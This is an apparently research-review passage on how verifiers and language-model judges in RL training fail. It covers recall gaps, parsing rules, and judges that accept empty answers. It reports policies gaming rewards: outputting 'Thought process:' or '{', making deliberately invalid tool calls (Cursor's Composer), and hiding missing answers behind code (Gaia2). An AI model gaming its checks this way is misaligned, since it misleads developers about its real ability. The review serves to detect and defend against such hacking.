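In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of three common verifiers. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answered questions from several training sets, and GPT-4o labeled each response as correct or incorrect. Its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

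Precision was about 99% or higher on all four maths sets, so an accepted answer was almost always right. Recall was lower:

| Verifier | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Maths average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

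The average recall of 86% in the paper's introduction is for verl's verifier alone, which mostly matches strings. The other two verifiers can interpret LaTeX and miss about half as many correct answers. A verifier would need to know the question to avoid some of the remaining errors. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Another wrote out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference had the equivalent symbol for choosing 4 items from n.

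Recall also fell as the models writing the responses got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on responses from two reasoning models and was higher on those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex questions whose answers verifiers tend to misjudge. If so, a policy will receive more false negatives as it improves during training.

### Two audits and what they counted

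Gupta and Joshi cite two audits with more alarming numbers. In one, four verifier configurations accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In the other, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The original papers show that neither figure is the share of correct responses that a training run would lose.

Xin's audit started from 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't affect their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore an error, and nobody has to judge individual cases.

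| Verifier | Gave a verdict | Accepted the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 100% | 95.2% |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (default) | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% |

Trivial details caused most of the failures. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the errors of Math-Verify's default configuration. Both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop followed. Conversions between fractions and decimals, such as "1/2" and "0.5", failed 25% of the time with the string normalizer and 19% with Math-Verify's plain-expression setting.

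This ranking seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' results, in which the string-matching verifier did worst, partly because Xin scored each verifier only on the forms it is meant to handle. The string normalizer rejected all sets and unreduced fractions, but the table excludes those rejections because it isn't meant to handle those forms. The audit also gives weight to rewrites that models may seldom produce. Math-Verify recognized 93% of correct answers in Huang and colleagues' real responses, probably because models usually write answers in the forms it expects. Xin acknowledges that the rewrites don't appear in equal proportions in real outputs. The audit included no training runs.

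The 38.5% comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 maths problems, then collected those that contained a boxed answer but were rejected by Prime Verifier, a common checker. Two language models reviewed the 226,000 rejected responses and agreed that 87,000 were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. Correct responses were most often wrongly rejected because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

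The paper's abstract describes this as over 38% of the model's responses, but the figure is a share of the rejected responses only. The 87,000 are about 9% of the roughly one million responses in total. Even if every response outside the rejected set was correct and accepted, recall would be about 90%, so the two papers' findings are roughly compatible.

### What rejection teaches a policy

If a verifier makes no false positives, then

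observed reward = (share of responses that are correct) × (share of correct responses that it accepts)

A policy can raise its reward by solving more problems or by writing more of its correct answers in a form the verifier recognizes. Suppose it solves 60% of problems and the verifier recognizes half of its correct answers, for an average reward of 0.30. If it learns to write 95% of its correct answers in the recognized form, the reward rises to 0.57, even though it still solves 60% of problems.

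GRPO pushes the policy toward the format the verifier recognizes, even when every response in a group is correct. If the verifier recognizes only one of four correct responses, that one becomes more likely and the other three become less likely. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add a `\boxed{}` command to pass Math-Verify. The reward models that favoured boxed answers in reWordBench create a similar incentive, but they can also favour a wrong answer if it is boxed.

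Learning the format does little harm in itself, and may be useful if other software will read the answers. But developers may mistake it for better reasoning, especially if they use the same verifier for training and testing. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing how answers are extracted can alone change a model's score on MATH, a standard set of problems, by up to 10 points.

The policy learns nothing from a question if the verifier rejects every correct response to it. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on difficult problems and found that, early in training, Prime Verifier marked no response correct for 50% of the questions, while their language-model reviewers marked none correct for 35%. So for about one question in seven, the policy produced a correct response but learned nothing from it.

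Checking rejected answers a second time recovers some of this. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to re-examine only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, which made training steps about 6% slower. The policy's average over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark they built from hard-to-verify questions, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average on the other three rose from 49.5% to 49.7%. With a maths-trained version of Qwen, the gain on those three was 1.6 points.

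Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a general-purpose language model in the same way, and their policy's average on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. But adding a language model also adds its false positives, and a policy hacked one of their fine-tuned verifiers during training.

### Composer's broken tool calls

In the audits, the second-ranked verifier never rejected a correct rewrite that it could process. All of its failures were crashes, timeouts or parsing errors. A training program can score these failures as zero or exclude them, and that choice matters most for agents, because they constantly produce text for other programs to parse.

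*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The training program originally discarded samples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it avoided a negative reward that way. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

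The training rule is enough to explain this behavior, though Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did it deliberately. On tasks the model usually fails, training can shift probability from valid attempts to broken calls, much as it shifted probability to unfinished responses when trainers filtered those out. The post doesn't report how common the broken calls became or how quickly the fix worked.

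A related problem with Cursor's Composer model did not involve parsing. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and at one point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because a question couldn't be penalized for bad code. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

### Four rules for unparsable output

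A trainer can give an unparsable output a reward of zero, penalize it, let the policy try again, or drop it. To compare these rules, suppose solving a task earns 1 and failing earns 0. Valid calls succeed 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, and the two are equally common. The trainer uses the overall average of 0.5 as its baseline. The table shows what a broken call is worth under each rule.

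| Treatment of a broken call | Easy task | Hard task | What becomes attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (valid call, for comparison) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Valid calls on both kinds of task |
| Penalty of 1 | −1 | −1 | Valid calls, or avoiding tools |
| Free retry | 0.9 | 0.1 | Neither, since errors cost nothing |
| Drop | 0.5 | 0.5 | Broken calls on hard tasks |

A dropped sample has no effect on the update, just like one whose reward equals the baseline, so dropping a sample here is equivalent to giving it a reward of 0.5. A valid call earns more than that on an easy task and less on a hard one, which matches the pattern Cursor saw. Cursor hasn't published its baseline, so the match is only suggestive. With a separate baseline for each task, as in GRPO, a broken call would be worth about as much as a valid one, so training wouldn't discourage it.

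Giving unparseable calls a reward of zero is the simplest rule that favors valid calls on both kinds of task. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to small models, giving no reward for tool calls that are empty or aren't valid JSON. But a broken call then earns the same as a valid call that fails, so a policy that can't yet solve any of its tasks gets no signal to fix its syntax.

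A penalty provides that signal. *Agent World Model* (2026) gives −1 for format errors, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, but 0 when a properly formed call gets an error from the server. With a penalty, however, the policy may stop using a tool that it sometimes calls incorrectly. Suppose success earns 1, 20% of the policy's calls are broken, the rest lead to success 60% of the time, and working without the tool succeeds 30% of the time. If a broken call earns 0, using the tool earns 0.48 on average, compared with 0.30 without it. If a broken call earns −1, the average with the tool falls to 0.28, slightly less than without it.

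Retrying resembles real use, where the finished agent usually receives an error message and can correct itself. But if the reward depends only on the final result, a successful run with ten broken calls gets the same reward as one with none, and training reinforces the broken calls along with the rest of the run. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains models to search the web, originally returned the parser's error message and let the model continue. This worked reasonably well with an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model often collapsed after about 40 training steps, producing so many malformed calls that training crashed. The paper fixed this by ending the run at the first malformed call and treating it as a format violation.

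That remedy also gives the policy no practice in recovering from errors. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) keeps the retries and adds a second reward for the share of tool calls that are valid, which is set to 0 if a run makes no calls. A policy could game this reward by adding trivial valid calls. Eight of them would raise the score of a run with one valid and one broken call from 0.5 to 0.9.

Dropping a run is reasonable when the policy did not cause the failure. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) excludes runs interrupted by its own infrastructure from both the update and the baseline. Counting them as zeros would penalize the policy for an outage and make the other runs in the group look better than they were. By contrast, a malformed call in the office tasks incurs a 0.1 penalty and ends the run in the second training stage. This distinction depends on sorting failures correctly, because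 a policy that can crash a service or make it time out could cause an "infrastructure failure" itself.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* similarly distinguishes malformed runs from unfinished ones. It excludes unfinished runs from the update but keeps their low reward in the group average. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes runs that exceed a limit and any run that gives no final answer. The stated aim is to avoid discouraging long exploration, but the rule also lets a policy avoid a penalty by giving no answer when it would probably be wrong.

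### When the judge's own verdict is unreadable

A judge also writes text that a program has to parse, so the same four rules apply, but now the policy may lose reward because of another model's mistake. Suppose a judge accepts every correct response when its verdict is readable, but the verdict is unreadable for 10% of short responses and 40% of long ones. If an unreadable verdict counts as zero, correct short responses earn 0.9 on average and correct long ones 0.6, and penalizing unreadable verdicts instead would widen this gap.

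Retrying is much safer here because it reruns only the judge. With up to three independent attempts, the averages become 0.999 and 0.936. An evaluation program from Hazy Research, a Stanford group, retries its judge and falls back on ordinary answer extraction if the judge still fails. Retries don't help if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a response that exceeds the judge's context window.

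If the trainer drops samples whose verdicts from the judge remain unreadable, the policy can avoid low scores as Composer did, in this case by writing text that derails the judge. Training would then favor such text on tasks the policy usually fails. Counting these samples as failures after several retries prevents this, though some correct answers will be marked wrong. Samples that went unscored because the judge's server was down can be dropped safely.

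A parser can also find a verdict the judge never gave. In one of Huang and colleagues' prompts, the judge must end with `\boxed{1}` if the answers match and `\boxed{0}` if they don't. Maths models use the same command for ordinary answers. If a judge solves a problem, boxes the answer, 1, and then reaches its token limit before giving a verdict, a parser looking for the last box would record an acceptance. Huang and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o avoids this because it uses a separate "Reward Score" label, which is unlikely to appear in a solution by accident.

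## Language-model judges that accept empty or contentless answers

A language-model judge can give a readable verdict and still wrongly accept a response that contains no answer. Many judges accept a single punctuation mark or a phrase such as "Thought process:", even when their instructions include the correct answer for comparison. This flaw has already ruined training runs, unlike most of the flaws in reWordBench.

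### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. Qwen2.5-7B's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model moved far from its starting point despite a penalty for doing so.

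After training, the policy answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

The exploit was probably easy to find, because step-by-step solutions often begin with phrases like these and the policy only had to stop after its first line.

### Ten contentless answers

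Zhao and colleagues then gave ten judges the same ten answers: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the two phrases above, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five test sets of 933 to 6,000 questions each. None of the ten contains a solution, so every acceptance is a false positive.

The table shows the false-positive rates, in percent, of seven judges on four of the test sets, averaged over the ten answers. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH is harder, and AIME is the hardest of the three. The last column shows the highest rate for any single answer on any test set.

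| Judge | Mixed subjects | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |

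A developer who checked only one test set could easily miss this failure. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank answer on the mixed subjects, but it accepted one on 58% of the MATH problems.

High accuracy on ordinary responses also doesn't show that a judge will reject contentless ones. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.88, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.90. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the same Qwen model and five other judges accepted none of the answers that people had rejected, in two samples of 100. Their instructions included worked examples, which may have helped, but samples of ordinary answers are also unlikely to include contentless ones such as a lone colon.

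### Model size, reasoning and voting

Larger judges are not reliably better at rejecting contentless answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest, but it hardly agreed with people on real answers, so it is useless as a judge. The acceptance rate was much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion. Size made little difference with Llama 3, where the 8-billion-parameter model accepted an average of 77% of contentless answers across five test sets and the 70-billion-parameter model accepted 81%.

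Zhao and colleagues also let four judges reason before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. These are the average false-positive rates before and after, in percent:

| Judge | Mixed subjects | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51 → 5 | 88 → 96 | 79 → 81 | 54 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 35 | 13 → 88 | 22 → 52 | 4 → 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 → 43 | 83 → 97 | 88 → 83 | 89 → 57 |
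| Llama 3 8B | 55 → 31 | 79 → 78 | 86 → 43 | 82 → 8 |

Reasoning and voting sometimes helped a lot, but on GSM8K they turned Qwen2.5-7B from one of the safer judges into one that accepted nearly anything. Because Zhao and colleagues changed both at once, the results don't show what each contributed, though voting can't do much when a judge makes the same mistake every time.

### Newer judges

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested more recent judges on 471 maths problems, using 14 answers that included symbols, random characters and false claims of correctness. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 3.2%, and almost never accepted the others. A test that used only opening phrases would have made it look safe. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other answers.

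Recent judges can therefore be much better, but the two models come from the same family and one still has a serious weakness. Lyu and colleagues chose judges that could share a single GPU with the training run, so their results provide little evidence about the latest commercial models.

### Training a judge on first sentences

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on responses that begin a solution but don't continue it. They randomly picked 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as a statement that the problem requires finding the mode, median and average, and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined 180,000 examples, which included none of the ten test answers.

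The repaired judges accepted the ten answers 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, and their highest single rates were 2.9% and 5.4%. The smaller judge's agreement with people was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning.

The added examples account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples alone, averaged 1.1%, with a highest rate of 11.5%, and its agreement with people was 0.91. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12.6%, although with different instructions. Most of the improvement may come from ordinary training on verdicts, and the added first sentences removed most of the remaining errors.

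Zhao and colleagues don't report any reinforcement learning with the repaired judges, which is the most important gap because the original problem appeared only when a policy trained against the judge. The ten test answers also resemble the new training examples, because most are short and look like the start of a solution. The tests don't cover random characters, false claims of correctness, or phrases from the end of a solution, such as remarks about checking one's work. Deliberate search finds more contentless answers that judges accept.

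### A hacked verifier and one that held up

A more accurate judge can be safer in training when policies write ordinary answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies wrote medical and scientific answers. Rewards from GPT-4o-mini rose much faster than a reference panel's scores, while rewards from the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to the panel's. But Huang and colleagues found that making a verifier more accurate could make it easier to exploit with contentless answers.

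They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to compare answers. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on responses that Math-Verify had rejected. They then used the model as a second check after Math-Verify while training Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o scored a sample of responses at each checkpoint to test whether the reward was accurate.

After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to write either a single "{" or a long string of random characters. The same verifier failed after about 400 steps on another maths dataset and about 200 on general science questions. In the science run, the policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level benchmark, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with Math-Verify alone. The DeepSeek model without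 fine-tuning, used in the same way on the first dataset, was less accurate but did not cause a collapse.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a *discriminative* verifier, which gives its verdict directly, whereas the *generative* verifiers write out their reasoning first. Over 550 steps, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% and did not collapse late in training.

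They then probed a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of contentless or deceptive answer on 471 problems. These are the acceptance rates for five of them, in percent:

| Verifier | Lone symbols | Random characters | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, original | 23.6 | 20.8 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 29.5 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
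| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers and suggest that misleading text can steer a generative verifier's reasoning before it reaches a verdict. xVerify is clearly more robust here, but the experiment doesn't show that its verdict format is the reason, since it also differs in size and training data. Zhao and colleagues required general-purpose judges to reply with a single word in their main tests, and some still accepted almost everything, so training on verdicts may matter more than the absence of written reasoning.

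The probes also don't explain why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned DeepSeek verifier. The original version accepted random characters twice as often as the fine-tuned one, and lone symbols nearly as often. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original.

### Which accepted answer a policy learns

Lyu and colleagues offer a more precise explanation. As with the triggers that Egashira and colleagues planted, a policy must already write a contentless answer sometimes before training can reinforce it. They define the *exposure* of such an answer as

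exposure = N · p · FPR

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of this answer, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is thus the number of undeserved rewards per step that the answer earns at the start.

The researchers' policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of about 175,000 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, and an otherwise similar policy did not exploit the judge in any of three training runs. For the other runs, the researchers planted the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6.

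Two further runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge illustrate the difference. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%. But in one run, the policy initially wrote "{" in 2.5% of its responses and "Thought process:" in only 0.7%. With 256 responses per step, the exposures were about 4.3 for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:". The policy began exploiting "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and later "Thought process:" replaced "{". Once most responses earn the undeserved reward, an answer that the judge accepts more often has the advantage.

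This also helps explain Huang and colleagues' result. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both DeepSeek verifiers, the fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of the others. With a group of eight and an acceptance rate q, that advantage is

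√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response was therefore worth about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one.

Blocking a single answer is a weak defence. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the first answer the policy had exploited, and the policy exploited a different one 10 to 20 steps later.

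These results come from one small policy on maths problems with whole-number answers. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs but only 3% in the two runs with Qwen2.5-7B, which is closer to what a real dataset might contain by accident.

### Code in place of an answer

An agent can also use a long response to hide that it has no answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. Details such as email IDs must match exactly, while a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compares free text such as the body of a message.

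In search tasks, the only action that counts is the final message to the user, so the reward depends heavily on the judge. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its tool calls until the judge accepted them. In one example, the agent had to find the contact with the most calendar events. It promised the result in its message, but then gave template code with counters and nested conditions and never named anyone.

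Froger and colleagues say the code overwhelmed the judge. The judge may also have taken the code for a description of the right method, but they tested neither explanation. They added a separate check of the message's style, which doesn't depend on the task, and the exploit stopped working in later experiments. They give no false-positive rates for the exploit. The finished verifier has a precision of 99% on 450 hand-labelled runs, but those came from agents completing benchmark tasks, which is a weaker test than training a policy against the verifier.

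### Why a judge accepts nothing at all

The best-supported explanation is that some judges solve the problem themselves, find that their result matches the reference answer, and reply YES without properly considering the response. Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. To test the explanation, they removed the question from the instructions, leaving the judge only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

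The experiment with reasoning and voting also fits this explanation. When allowed to reason, all four judges accepted contentless answers most often on GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME, which is what we would expect if they had to solve the problem first. Nobody seems to have checked directly whether judges accept such answers mainly on problems they can solve. Without reasoning, Llama 3 70B accepted contentless answers on 89% of AIME problems, far more than it could plausibly solve, so its errors there must have another cause.

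Removing the question isn't a dependable fix either. With Zhao and colleagues' instructions and no question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 12% of MATH problems. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense, yet the same model accepted the phrase on 86% of their problems. The problems differed too, but the wording of the instructions probably matters a lot.

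A second possible cause is the layout of the judge's input. In Zhao and colleagues' standard instructions, the reference answer comes right after the response. If the response is blank or ends in a colon, the judge may read the reference as the response's conclusion. They didn't test this by rearranging the fields. The layout can't be the whole explanation, because removing the question leaves the response next to the reference, and judges also fail when the reference comes first. General-Verifier does seem to have a specific problem with empty fields, since it accepted a blank on 67% of MATH problems but a full stop on only 1%.

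The judge may also fill in a missing answer from the reference. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference was 0.3 and the policy wrote only "{". The fine-tuned verifier reasoned that this was a set containing 0.3 and that a set with one element is equivalent to the number itself. This could explain why an opening brace works so well, but it is a single case.

Finally, judges may have had little training on input like this. The success of Zhao and colleagues' repair is consistent with that, but it shows only that training helps, not what was wrong before. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on most problems and random characters on none. Unfamiliarity is a better fit for another of Huang and colleagues' examples, in which the verifier copied out a long string of random characters and then declared it equivalent to 2039191 without giving a reason.

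## Testing a scorer for blind spots

A developer can test a scorer before training by giving it responses whose quality is already known. *Fuzzing*, a method from software testing, generates many awkward inputs and looks for any fault. A paired test changes one property of a response to look for a particular fault. Neither method covers every response a policy might write, so some checks have to continue during training.

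### Fuzzing a verifier

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to rule-based verifiers to find *silent false positives*, Ray's term for completions c that the verifier accepts (A(c) = 1) but that are incorrect (T(c) = 0). Nothing crashes, and the training log shows an ordinary reward.

Ray's program starts from simple tasks with known answers and makes completions by applying a fixed list of changes. In arithmetic, a completion might give two contradictory answers or lack the marker for the final answer. A tool call might name the wrong tool or contain the same field twice. A coding solution might contain memorized answers to the visible tests, or print the expected output without returning it. Each change has a known effect on correctness, so nobody has to grade the results. Two verifiers, one lenient and one strict, then score every completion. If only the lenient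 verifier accepts a completion, that suggests it is missing a check.

Ray built common faults into the lenient verifiers on purpose. Over ten runs, they accepted on average 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none. Adding the checks one at a time gave these shares of wrong completions still accepted:

| Task | Original fault | Accepted at first | After each added check |
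|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Takes the first number in the text | 83% | Marked final answer 23%, no contradictions 23%, tight tolerance 0% |
| Tool calls | Checks only that the required fields exist | 87% | Right tool 75%, right values 37%, no extra fields 25%, no duplicates 12%, nothing around the call 0% |
| Code | Accepts printed output | 55% | Right return value 26%, hidden tests 0% |

These percentages depend on how many completions target each planted fault, so they don't estimate how common such faults are in real verifiers. The strict verifiers' zeros are also unsurprising, since Ray designed them with the same faults in mind.

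A false-positive rate of zero means little unless the tester also reports how many completions the verifier could parse. In tests of existing software, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong maths completions. All 10 contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on whether the task requires a marker. A verifier based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all completions, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them.

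Ray then let a simple learning program choose among fixed completion templates. With the lenient maths verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, although only 17% of the chosen completions were correct. With the strict verifier, the average reward was 0.91 and 91% were correct. The templates included faulty ones from the start, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would write such completions.

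Rescoring a training log with a repaired scorer takes little compute and shows how urgent the repair is. *A-RSI* (2026), which trains image-reading models on problems generated by a program, ran 16,000 checks on its answer checker and found 220 failures. All were on multiple-choice questions, where the checker accepted the right option even if unrelated or ambiguous text followed. A stricter version passed every check, but it changed only one score when run on 16,000 real responses from the training log. The policy had rarely triggered the fault, though a policy may still find such a fault later in training.

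### Paired tests

| Possible fault | What to change | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text removed before scoring | Only the text beyond the suspected limit | The score stays exactly the same |
| Weak language | Only the language of the response | The score moves, or right and wrong answers get closer scores |
| Sensitivity to format | Only the notation or layout | The score moves |
| Acceptance of contentless answers | The whole response, to a blank or a stock phrase | The scorer accepts it |

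Test responses should go through the same code as responses in training, because a reward model tested on its own may receive text that the training pipeline would have cut.

Suppose a developer runs a tail-replacement test on 200 responses of 3,000 tokens each, all to prompts of 500 tokens, without knowing the pipeline's token limit. The developer replaces everything after a chosen token in each response with an equally long passage from an answer to another question, then scores both versions.

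| Text replaced after token | Average score | Average size of the change | Scores exactly unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.10 | | |
| 2,500 | 2.10 | 0 | 200 of 200 |
| 1,600 | 2.10 | 0 | 200 of 200 |
| 1,500 | 1.74 | 0.41 | 0 of 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.80 | 0 of 200 |

The reward model receives nothing after a point between tokens 1,500 and 1,600 of the response. Halving that interval seven more times places the cut after token 1,548, which is 2,048 tokens including the 500-token prompt. If the limit covers prompt and response together, using 100-token prompts should move the cut to token 1,948.

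If every score had moved by about 0.01 instead, the endings would have reached the reward model but had little effect on its scores. This could well happen, since Qi and colleagues found that reward models trained on half of each response did about as well on a benchmark as those trained on all of it. Raising the length limit would fix truncation but not this second problem. To tell the two apart, the developer should also score some unchanged responses twice, because hardware rounding can alter the last decimal places even when the input is the same.

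In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran related tests on reward models for maths, removing the question, the first half of the solution or the last half and measuring how much the scores and rankings changed. Removing the question generally changed the score least. When one of these models picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four test sets was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single solution. A developer who saw such a small change could wrongly conclude that the pipeline was dropping the question.

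The test is harder with a judge that samples its verdicts, because they can change by chance. Detecting a drop in acceptance from 70% to 65% would take well over 1,000 verdicts on each version, if the verdicts are independent. A developer with access to the code can instead decode the tokens that reach the scorer and read them, which is quicker.

### Changing the language, the format or the content

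To find out whether a policy could gain by switching languages, the tester should translate one right and one wrong answer to each question but leave the prompt in its original language. If both scores rise equally, the scorer favours the new language. If the scores move closer together, it is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in that language. Translating the answers back and scoring them again gives a rough idea of how much of the change came from the translation program.

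Format tests also need both right and wrong answers. In another test of its reward, *A-RSI* scored seven versions of an answer to each of 1,000 problems. A correct boxed answer always beat a wrong one, but putting a wrong answer in the required format always raised its reward too. The reward adds a format bonus, weighted λ_fmt, and a penalty for not finishing properly, weighted λ_stop, to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correct answer therefore beats a wrong one by at least

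1 − λ_fmt − λ_stop

which is positive for the chosen weights. The bonus can't make a wrong answer beat a right one, but on problems the policy can't solve, it can still gain reward by formatting its wrong answers.

A tester also has to check that an edit changes only what it should. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. It used a language model to confirm that each stylistic edit preserved the meaning, and people inspected pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. Most stylistic edits barely changed the scores.

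In the same work, Gupta and Joshi report that rephrasing the responses of a policy trained against a process reward model removed 43% of its gain in reward. A scorer can thus seem insensitive to style on ordinary solutions and still reward the particular style that a policy develops. Repeating the paired tests on responses from later in training would catch this.

For contentless answers, the highest acceptance rate of any single answer matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one that works. If a judge accepts a given answer on none of 1,000 questions, that answer's true acceptance rate on such questions is probably below about 0.3%, but this bound doesn't apply to other answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a search through judges' own likely outputs for tokens that flip a verdict. On 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the search found tokens that pushed the false-positive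 rate above 90%, although more natural additions had much less effect. Further training against these tokens helped, but a new search still found tokens with false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%.

### Comparing with a second scorer

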